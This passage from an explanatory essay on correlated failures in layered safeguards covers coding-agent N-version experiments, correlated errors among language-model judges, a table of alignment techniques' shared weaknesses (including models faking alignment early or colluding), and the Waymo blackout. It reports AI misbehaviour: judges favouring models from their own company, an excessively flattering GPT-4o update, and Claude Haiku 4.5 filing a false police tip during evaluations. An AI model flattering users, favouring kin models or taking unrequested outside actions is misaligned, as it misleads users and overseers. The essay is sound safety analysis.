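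Voting doesn't necessarily help. If three programs each fail independently on half the hard inputs, the majority is also wrong on half of them, so the trio is only as reliable as one program. If each program fails on 60% of the hard inputs, the majority is wrong on about 65%, so voting makes the system less reliable.

Difficulty also seems to matter for AI safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that it accounted for 71% of the association among most pairs of safeguards on one language model, but only about half that share on a second.

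### Designs that are hard to defeat together

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that all the teams work in broadly the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that must use different methods, so that inputs which are hard for one method may be easy for the other. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and a covariance replaces the variance:

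P(both fail) = (mean of θ for method A) × (mean of θ for method B) + covariance of the two

The covariance between two methods' failure probabilities can be negative, so deliberately different designs can fail together less often than independence would predict. Suppose method A fails half the time on 1% of inputs, and method B fails half the time on a different 1%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 25 inputs in a million, but these two never fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the difference from the independent estimate depends on the covariance, which engineers cannot learn by inspecting how different the designs look.

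Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it. He proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted from other sources. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio indicates shared blind spots. In the pharmacy, a program that misses 1 in 100 of the model's wrong doses and 1 in 1,000 of the pharmacists' invented ones would have a ratio of 10. The pharmacists would need a larger test to trust that figure, since it is based on only two missed errors.

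Ghanem also points out a loophole in the usual rules about independent checking. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer, but the developer and checker could meet all three conditions and still license the same model, or use models trained on much the same public text.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

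John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested the independence assumption. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

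Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared teacher cannot explain the overlap.

About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Several students needed to test whether three points lay on a straight line, which meant checking for an angle of either 180 degrees or zero, and some forgot one of these. Four others compared the cosines instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, because an earlier experiment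 had removed ambiguities from the specification. The students gave very similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest.

Most of the students had little professional experience, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Still, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others. Without dismissing the use of multiple versions, Knight and Leveson concluded that an engineer who assumes the versions fail independently will overestimate the system's reliability.

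### The same problem for coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, using 23 models from several developers. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million inputs.

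Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than the one for the students' programs, but each input counts once whether two programs fail on it or 20. The 21 programs that did fail form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of these 121 pairs, the two programs came from different agents or were written in different programming languages.

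Most of the overlap came from one geometry problem. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, and they did find a real ambiguity about angles. But the circle mistake looks more like the students' errors, a plausible shortcut that many programmers take.

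Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, which they call the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. This drop overstates the benefit, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times while the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting is good at overruling a single bad program. But the worst groups still failed 419 times, which is also the number of joint failures among the programs in each language, so voting apparently did little about the mistake that many programs shared.

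In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve a more varied set of tasks, 224 competition problems in five programming languages. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement they would have if the programs had failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups drawn from a single model achieved only about a quarter. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. The best pairing of models was slightly less reliable than its stronger member alone.

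Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same reasoning error. Comparing which tests two programs fail can therefore miss a common cause that produces different failures in each.

### How often language models share mistakes

Many AI developers use one model to check another or let several models vote, so it matters how often different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did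 models that were individually more accurate.

When one model marks another's work, mistakes that both models make distort the results, because the judge will mark them as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that judges favour similar models and that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

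Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in programming, where stronger models failed less alike. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues checked whether two wrong models give the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs fail the same tests more often than chance would predict. Faulty exam questions may also contribute. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models agreed on a "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. Better models get more of the sound questions right, so flawed questions make up a larger share of their recorded errors and could make them look more alike than they are. Neither trend necessarily holds for the newest models.

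The size of the overlap varies with the task, but it is often large. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3 is typical. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of AI in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for what such a correlation costs. If N voters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent voters:

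N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones. Adding more attempts can never raise that number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, which here is about 3.3. By the same formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent ones.

Voting can be less accurate than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers, and the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

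An average correlation may also be the wrong figure for a safety case. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used votes from 28 models, allows errors to be more closely linked on bad cases than on good ones. Three models that screen the pharmacy's answers might disagree about which harmless answers to block, and so look diverse, yet all approve the same dangerous one. The chain would need to measure separately how often they approve the same dangerous answers. If it can tolerate the extra false alarms, it might also do better to block an answer when any one model objects than to require a majority.

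### Whether alignment techniques share weaknesses

AI companies hope that several imperfect ways of making a model safe will together be enough, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this depends on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed under the same conditions.

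Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning a model, meaning getting it to behave as intended:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- AI feedback: another model gives the ratings, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that it will do better than its imperfect lessons.
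- Debate: two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty and adjust it.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined result.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

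They then asked which of seven conditions might defeat each technique. Developers may be unwilling to bear a technique's cost. Models may become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Several models may collude. Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make it misbehave much more widely (emergent misalignment). Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. A model may apply the wrong lesson from its safety training in new situations.

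| Technique | Cost | Capability leap | Early faking | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Wrong lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
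| Iterated amplification | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | yes | no | unclear | no | no | no |

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) have nearly the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only one condition, the wrong lesson, threatens both. They are an attractive pair in theory, but we don't yet know whether debate works in practice.

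Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Each "yes" means that a condition could plausibly defeat a technique. They do not estimate how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail. In the terms of the beta-factor model, they list candidate shared causes but do not estimate β. Two techniques that share five unlikely weaknesses might be safer together than two that share one likely weakness. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which developers normally add to training and which may have different weaknesses.

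### When diversity still pays

Correlated protections can still be worth having. In the beta-factor example, adding the second protection cut failures from 1,000 to 51 per million demands, roughly a twentyfold improvement. The developer would be wrong to claim a thousandfold improvement, which would require the two protections to fail independently.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that a second version also protects a buyer whose first one is unusually poor, since software quality varies widely even when teams follow the same process. The voting results for coding agents fit this well. An operator who knows which model is best may do better to use it alone, as in the test on Colombian law. But the operator knows this only for the kinds of question in the test, and the highest-scoring model could still be the one with a serious failure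 that nobody has listed.

Combining protections is especially useful when a disagreement between them can trigger a safe response. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely by other means. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. The pharmacy could send a question to a pharmacist whenever two models gave different answers. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, so all 15 can have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of them. Disagreement would have flagged every other error, but with 15 models it might also have flagged many correct answers.

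Separate protections help most if they work on different principles. Aircraft carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude from different physical measurements, which Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity. The pharmacy's weekly limit on painkillers is similar, because it depends on the number of packs and not on what the customer wrote. A confusing message might mislead two language models at once, but it cannot change the count. Ghanem argues that fixed rules and mathematical proofs can restore independence in this way, though only for the faults they cover. Protections built to the same requirement may still fail together if the people who wrote it overlooked something.

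Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether separate software versions are worth this risk. Airbus used them in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor. By 2001 nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse versions, but Littlewood and colleagues thought there was too little published data to tell how much the diversity had contributed. Airbus did not rely on software diversity to get its aircraft certified.

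## Finding common causes that nobody listed

An engineer can put a shared cause into the beta-factor model only after somebody has found it. Engineers have five main ways to look. The power cut that left Waymo's driverless taxis blocking streets in San Francisco is a good case to try them on, because the individual cars mostly behaved as their designers intended.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

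A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in uncertain cases a car may send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross, and it waits for the reply. The assistant advises the car but does not drive it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

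In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave most of this timeline:

- **About noon:** Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars cope well for several hours.
- **About 3 pm:** Power fails at Waymo's own facilities, and the company starts calling some cars back.
- **About 5 pm:** Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and replies slow down.
- **5:46 pm:** Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine, as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) recounts.
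- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspends the service.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it apparently mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reported that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

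The power cut affected the cars in several ways at once. It turned off traffic signals, so more cars requested help, and it jammed the streets, which gave the cars more reasons to stop. It also disrupted mobile networks. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) cites a Waymo spokesperson who said that the effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In its later accounts, Waymo blamed the number of requests, so it is unclear how much the network contributed.

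The assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, far from the blackout, but every car depended on the same group. Two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number on duty worldwide at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000. City staff who wanted a car moved had to call a Waymo hotline. According to The Voice of San Francisco, they called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. The surge had therefore weakened two protections: the assistants who could get a car moving and the hotline for reporting a stuck car.

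### How a queue turns a delay into a standstill

An example with invented figures shows why the trouble could start so suddenly. Suppose 800 cars share a group of assistants who can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day the cars send 500 an hour, which the assistants can easily handle. In a blackout each moving car asks for help five times an hour, and demand jumps to 4,000 requests an hour.

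At first the backlog grows by about 47 cars a minute. It then grows more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests, and it levels off when the cars still moving send only as many requests as the assistants can answer:

moving cars = 1,200 / 5 = 240

stopped cars = 800 − 240 = 560

average wait = 560 / 1,200 hours = 28 minutes

After a quarter of an hour, about 400 cars would be waiting. Doubling the number of assistants would still leave 320 cars stopped for eight minutes each. If each car asked only once an hour, demand would be at most 800 requests an hour and no lasting queue would form. A planner who looked at daily averages would miss the queue, because demand on a day with three hours of blackout averages about 940 requests an hour, well within capacity.

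Researchers had studied this kind of overload years earlier. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a remote support centre for driverless vehicles whose requests arrive in groups, and mentions dense platoons of vehicles as one possible reason for the grouping.

### An inventory of what the protections share

The cheapest search needs only a spreadsheet. The team lists every protection, including the human ones, and writes down what each needs in order to work: base model, training data, test sets, cloud region, network, power, staff and reviewers. It then asks what each of those needs in turn. Anything that appears under two protections is a candidate common cause. Part of the pharmacy's inventory might look like this:

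| Dependency | Assistant | Checking program | Pharmacist who takes difficult questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' leaflets | yes | yes | yes |
| Rented language model | yes | no | no |
| The chain's cloud region | yes | yes | yes, to see the questions |
| Test questions by the same two authors | yes | yes | no |

The first row is the most worrying, because a misprinted leaflet could mislead the pharmacist as well as both programs. The last row is easy to forget, because the test questions aren't used while the service is running. But if the people who wrote the questions never thought of liquid medicines, neither program has been tested on them.

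Inventories record dependencies but usually not their capacity. At Waymo, an inventory would have shown that every car relied on one group of assistants, but not whether that group had 70 people or 700. Someone still had to ask how many requests could arrive at once.

These searches are also limited by what suppliers will disclose. The pharmacy chain cannot see what data the AI company trained its model on. Outsiders have the same difficulty with driverless cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies asked how often remote assistants intervene refused to answer.

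### Aviation's three analyses

In 1989 a fan disc burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The aircraft had three systems so that it could survive the loss of any one, but their lines ran close together in the tail. Aircraft makers now look for common causes like this with ARP4761, a set of guidelines from the standards body SAE International, last revised in December 2023. The guidelines divide the search into three analyses.

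In **zonal safety analysis**, analysts go through the aircraft one compartment at a time, list everything installed there, and ask what a burst pipe or a loss of cooling air would do to all of it. For an AI service, a zone can be a data centre, a cloud region or an administrator's account. If the pharmacy runs the assistant, the checking program and the alarm that reports their faults from one account, one wrong setting could switch off all three.

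**Particular risks analysis** starts from an outside event, such as a bird strike or a bursting engine, and follows it through every zone. The pharmacy could start with a recall of a common heart tablet. On the morning of the recall, the leaflets are wrong, questions triple, and the pharmacists who should handle the difficult ones are on the phone to worried patients. An analyst who studied the leaflets, the software and the staff rota separately might find each adequate.

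**Common mode analysis** is a search for a shared design or process that could make several components fail. On an aircraft, all the flight computers might contain resistors from the same bad batch. Analysts always include software in the search. In an AI service, the assistant and its checker might share a base model, a software library, or a written policy.

The analyses produce separation requirements, for example that two hydraulic lines must not run through the same compartment or that the alarm must run from its own account. Engineers begin the analyses while the design can still change, and repeat them as it develops.

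A particular risks analysis would probably have found the problem in San Francisco. A power cut is an obvious event to choose, and an analyst who traced its effects through the traffic lights, the phone masts and the depots would soon have reached the assistants. Common mode analysis might have found the problem too, because every car ran the same rule about when to ask for help. A zonal analysis could easily have suggested there was no problem, because the assistants worked thousands of miles away.

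All three analyses depend on what people put on their lists, and the list of outside events is particularly open-ended. Aviation has had decades of accidents to build its list from, but operators of AI services have had only a few years.

### Testing the protections together

Inventories and the aviation analyses yield suspected causes, but not how often protections really fail together. For that, testers have to give all the protections the same inputs. Suppose the pharmacy adds a second model that reviews whole answers, and wants to know whether it misses the same faults as the checking program. The testers would:

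1. collect 10,000 faulty answers, as many as possible from real use, and give every one to both protections;
2. count how many each protection misses and how many both miss;
3. calculate the correlation between the misses;
4. sort the answers by difficulty and compare the protections again within each group.

Say each protection misses 500 answers and both miss the same 250. If they failed independently, only about 25 would get past both. A common measure for yes-or-no results is the phi coefficient, which is 0 when two failures are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. If both protections miss a proportion p of the answers:

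φ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p × (1 − p)) = (0.025 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 ≈ 0.47

Some of this correlation may come from questions that are hard for any checker, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Suppose 1,000 of the answers concern three or more medicines, and each protection misses 400 of those and 100 of the other 9,000. Difficulty alone would produce about 161 joint misses. The other 89 need another explanation, such as shared leaflets, so the testers should compare the joint misses with the inventory.

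The testers need a measure of difficulty from outside the system, such as how often pharmacists disagree about an answer. If they call an answer hard because both protections missed it, they will hide the common causes they are looking for. Even with a good measure, some of the 89 may only reflect differences in difficulty within the groups.

Joint tests normally send inputs one at a time, while everything else is working. Waymo could have tested a car at thousands of dark junctions and got excellent results, because an assistant would have answered each request promptly. The cars delayed one another only when many of their requests were in the same queue.

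### Disturbing a shared resource on purpose

Software companies look for such links by breaking things deliberately, which engineers call fault injection. Netflix has a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, and its engineers have also practised losing an entire cloud region. A team can do the same by picking a resource from its inventory, writing down how the service should behave without it, and then removing it or slowing it down. Any difference between the prediction and the result is a finding. Slowing a resource often reveals more than stopping it. The pharmacy's assistant, for example, ordered the painkillers twice because a reply came late, and it might have behaved correctly if the ordering system had been switched off.

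The disturbance has to be large enough to use all of the resource's capacity. Twenty cars on a closed track would not keep 70 assistants busy, so the test would show nothing about the queue. Waymo could instead have simulated a thousand cars in a city with a third of its traffic lights out, and sent the simulated requests to real assistants for an evening. This would have given the clearest warning of the five methods, because it would have estimated how many cars would stop.

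Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless car safety, wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills at its test sites and invite city officials, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley co-wrote an article proposing that regulators require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

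A drill tests only the disturbance that somebody chose, and a simulation also omits whatever its builders did not think of. Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so one car might have to move before answering the next car's request for help would do any good. A simulation that treated each car separately would not show this. Disturbing the live service avoids such omissions, but it can hurt people, and nobody will cause a citywide blackout to test robotaxis.

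### Coding past failures and near misses

Nuclear regulators learn about common causes from operating records. Analysts for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's common-cause failure database record the cause of each event separately from its coupling factor, which is whatever allowed that cause to affect several components. If two pumps fail because a technician set both wrongly, the cause is the wrong setting, and the coupling factor is that one person serviced both pumps using the same procedure. Having different people service the pumps would weaken the coupling even if technicians still made mistakes. The analysts also record near misses, in which components were degraded but still working.

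In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose dividing the causes of incidents involving AI agents into system factors, such as training data, contextual factors, such as a web page with hidden instructions, and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. One of their examples is OpenAI's April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. An analyst looking for common causes would add that the model itself was the coupling factor, because the update reached everyone who used it. If an assistant and the system reviewing its work had both been built on that model, both would have become too flattering on the same day.

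In the blackout, the cause was the loss of power, and the coupling factors were the single group of assistants and the identical rule in every car. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages, so someone who coded those outages only by outcome would have recorded a success each time. If Waymo had also recorded how long cars waited for a reply, coding might have given a warning by showing that the wait grew with the number of dark signals.

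Outside analysts depend on what companies release. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how Waymo at first refused to tell the Commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo published its count of stops three weeks later. The method also cannot find a shared cause that has not yet produced a failure or a near miss.

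### Whether Waymo could have foreseen it

Waymo said the scale of the outage presented a "unique challenge". It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet. It told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue to address in the current rulemaking. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. In the invented queue, reducing requests this way helped more than doubling the staff did.

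Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable". He considered it an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble. He also told Reuters, in a story carried by Insurance Journal as *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake.

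Koopman seems to be right that the problem was foreseeable. Hindsight makes any search look easier than it was, but this one only required asking what happens when the power fails across a city, and California often has power cuts. His point about timing is harder to judge. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems until about 5 pm, while the head of the city's emergency department told the supervisors that trouble began almost immediately. Waymo also said it delayed suspending the service so that passengers could finish their journeys.

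Fixing the problem with dark signals did not remove other shared causes. In July 2026 idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). In November several got stuck on flooded streets and Waymo paused its service, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). A team that worked backwards from the outcome, many cars stopped in the road at once, might have found all three causes together.

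Less than a week after the floods, Waymo announced another pause before a forecast storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Taking cars off the road protects against any way a storm might stop them, including ways nobody has listed. But it only works for events that can be forecast, which excludes earthquakes.

### When to stop searching

Like two audit teams, two groups can search for shared causes separately and compare their lists. The overlap gives an estimate of how many causes both have missed. Biologists use the same calculation to count fish in a lake:

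total causes ≈ (found by group A × found by group B) / found by both

If group A finds 12 causes, group B finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 15. The groups have found 14 of them, so perhaps one is missing. If only 3 causes are on both lists, the estimate is 40, of which the groups have found 19, so it is much too early to stop searching. The formula assumes that the groups search independently and that every cause is equally easy to find. In practice both groups tend to find the obvious causes, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. It therefore helps if the groups use different methods, such as an inventory and a set of drills.

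When deciding whether to keep searching, the team should also look at what its latest findings have changed. If the last few causes all led back to a resource whose loss it has already tested at full load, more searching will probably add little. If the latest cause forced a design change, the team should continue. It should also continue while any serious dependency remains untested, however long the list is.

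Searching cannot prove that a shared cause is absent. If two protections were independent, they might fail together once in a million demands. When a test of 10,000 inputs finds no joint failure, the true rate could still, by the rule of three, be almost 300 times higher than that. Even a much larger test covers only the conditions it was run under, and the shared cause might lie outside them, such as a storm, a new supplier or next month's model update.

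A safety case should therefore allow for common causes even when a search has found none. Britain's nuclear regulator generally expects engineers to claim no better than one common-cause failure in 100,000 demands, which it regards as the best figure anyone could support for a simple system. The lowest failure rate that engineers can claim for protections built on language models should presumably be much higher.

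## Correcting a safety case after a failure it did not list

A safety case can become wrong after it is written, as customers find new uses for the system or a supplier updates the model. Sooner or later, a failure occurs that the hazard list did not include. Somebody then has to notice it, work out which claim in the safety case it disproves, and repair both the system and the argument.

### How field evidence reaches the argument

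A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold that shows when the claim is false. UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, asks developers to attach such indicators to their claims. The pharmacy chain claims that fewer than 1 in 20,000 answers about doses reach a customer with a wrong figure. Suppose its pharmacists check a random 2,000 of these answers every week. If the claim is true, they should find a wrong dose about once in ten weeks, and the chance of finding two or more in the same week is about 0.5%. With a threshold of two in a week, the chain will get a false alarm about once every four years. If the true rate is ten times the claimed one, the alarm will come after about four weeks on average.

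Ordinary business metrics, such as user ratings, do not serve this purpose, because users may rate a harmful conversation highly. The woman whom the assistant congratulated for giving up her heart tablets would probably have given that conversation five stars.

Indicators can also test the assumptions behind a claim. The chain assumes that its leaflets are current and that its test questions resemble real ones, so it could track the age of the oldest leaflet and the share of customers who ask about several medicines at once. Either figure might change months before anyone receives a wrong dose.

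But an indicator of this kind only covers claims that somebody has written down. For omitted hazards, the chain can count incidents that match no entry in its hazard log and compare the total with the number expected from the Good-Turing estimate. If the estimate was 0.18%, the next 10,000 sessions should contain about 18 failures of a new type. If reviewers find 60, customers are probably using the assistant in ways that the first sample did not capture.

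Near-miss reports are another source. A pharmacist may talk a customer out of stopping her tablets and not think to report it. No accident record will mention the conversation because nobody was harmed, but it reveals the same fault as a death would. Staff will report near misses only if it is quick and gets nobody into trouble. OpenAI used to publish examples of misaligned behaviour irregularly, often waiting until it had several. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a new system in which any employee can flag a case for investigation and ask the company to publish it, although technical staff decide whether to publish.

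These reports have no effect unless someone uses them to revise the argument. In a dynamic safety case, which is designed to be updated, every claim has an owner, a list of its supporting evidence, the version of the system that the evidence describes, and its indicators. When the AI company updates the pharmacy's model, the software that stores the case can mark every test result from the old version as out of date. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim's owner gets a message and has to respond.

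Some companies review their safety documents on a fixed schedule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models the company has released and some it uses only internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI undertakes, under European rules, to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. This second rule probably matters more, because six months is a long time for a service with a billion users. It would be more useful if an unexpected failure also triggered a revision.

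### The delay before anyone notices

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

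If the same model had sent a false tip every day, about 60 would have gone out before anyone intervened. A simple indicator might have shortened the delay. For example, a developer could record every form a model submits to an outside website and set the threshold at one submission the task did not call for.

For a service used by the public, the delay depends heavily on how many people complain. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant encourages ten customers a year to stop a prescribed medicine, and one in ten reports it. On average, the first report will arrive after a year, by which time ten customers will have had the bad advice. If half of them reported it, the first report would arrive after about ten weeks, when two customers had had the advice. Making complaints easier could therefore protect more people than making repairs faster.

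### Repairing the system and the case

Once somebody has noticed, the repair has eight parts. Here they are for the heart tablets.

1. **Contain the risk.** The chain sends every conversation that mentions a prescribed medicine to a pharmacist until it understands the failure.
2. **Find the claim that was defeated.** The writers had claimed that controlling three hazards was enough to make the assistant safe. The test results on doses are as accurate as ever, so running those tests again would repair nothing.
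3. **Ask whether the omission is one hazard or a class.** It might concern heart tablets, all prescribed medicines, or any risky decision that a customer mentions. Reviewers search old conversations for each of these in turn and keep widening the search until it stops producing failures.
4. **Redo the hazard analysis around the cause.** The cause was the model's tendency to agree with people, so the team asks what else that could affect. A customer with chest pain might insist that she does not need a doctor. The team had already listed missed emergencies and believed it had them under control, and now it has to reopen that entry.
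5. **Change the system.** The chain might add a check that detects when a customer has stopped a medicine, or keep the pharmacists permanently.
6. **Change the argument.** The writers add the hazard, a claim about it, evidence and an indicator. They also record why their first analysis missed it.
7. **Fix in advance the test the remedy must pass.** The chain writes down what will count as a failure, who will count, for how long, and what result would show that the remedy has not worked. It has to do this before it releases the change.
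8. **Have it reviewed again.** An independent assessor looks at the new case before the chain lifts the temporary measures.

Patching a system after a failure does not correct its safety case. The pharmacy could add a line to the assistant's instructions telling it never to praise anyone for stopping heart tablets. The safety case would still state that there were only three hazards, and the assistant might praise the next customer for giving up her insulin. The chain could instead correct the safety case without patching the assistant, by admitting that the assistant is unsafe for people on prescribed medicine and limiting the claim to everyone else. But the safety case would then describe a service the chain does not run, unless the chain also kept those customers out.

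### Waymo and the school buses

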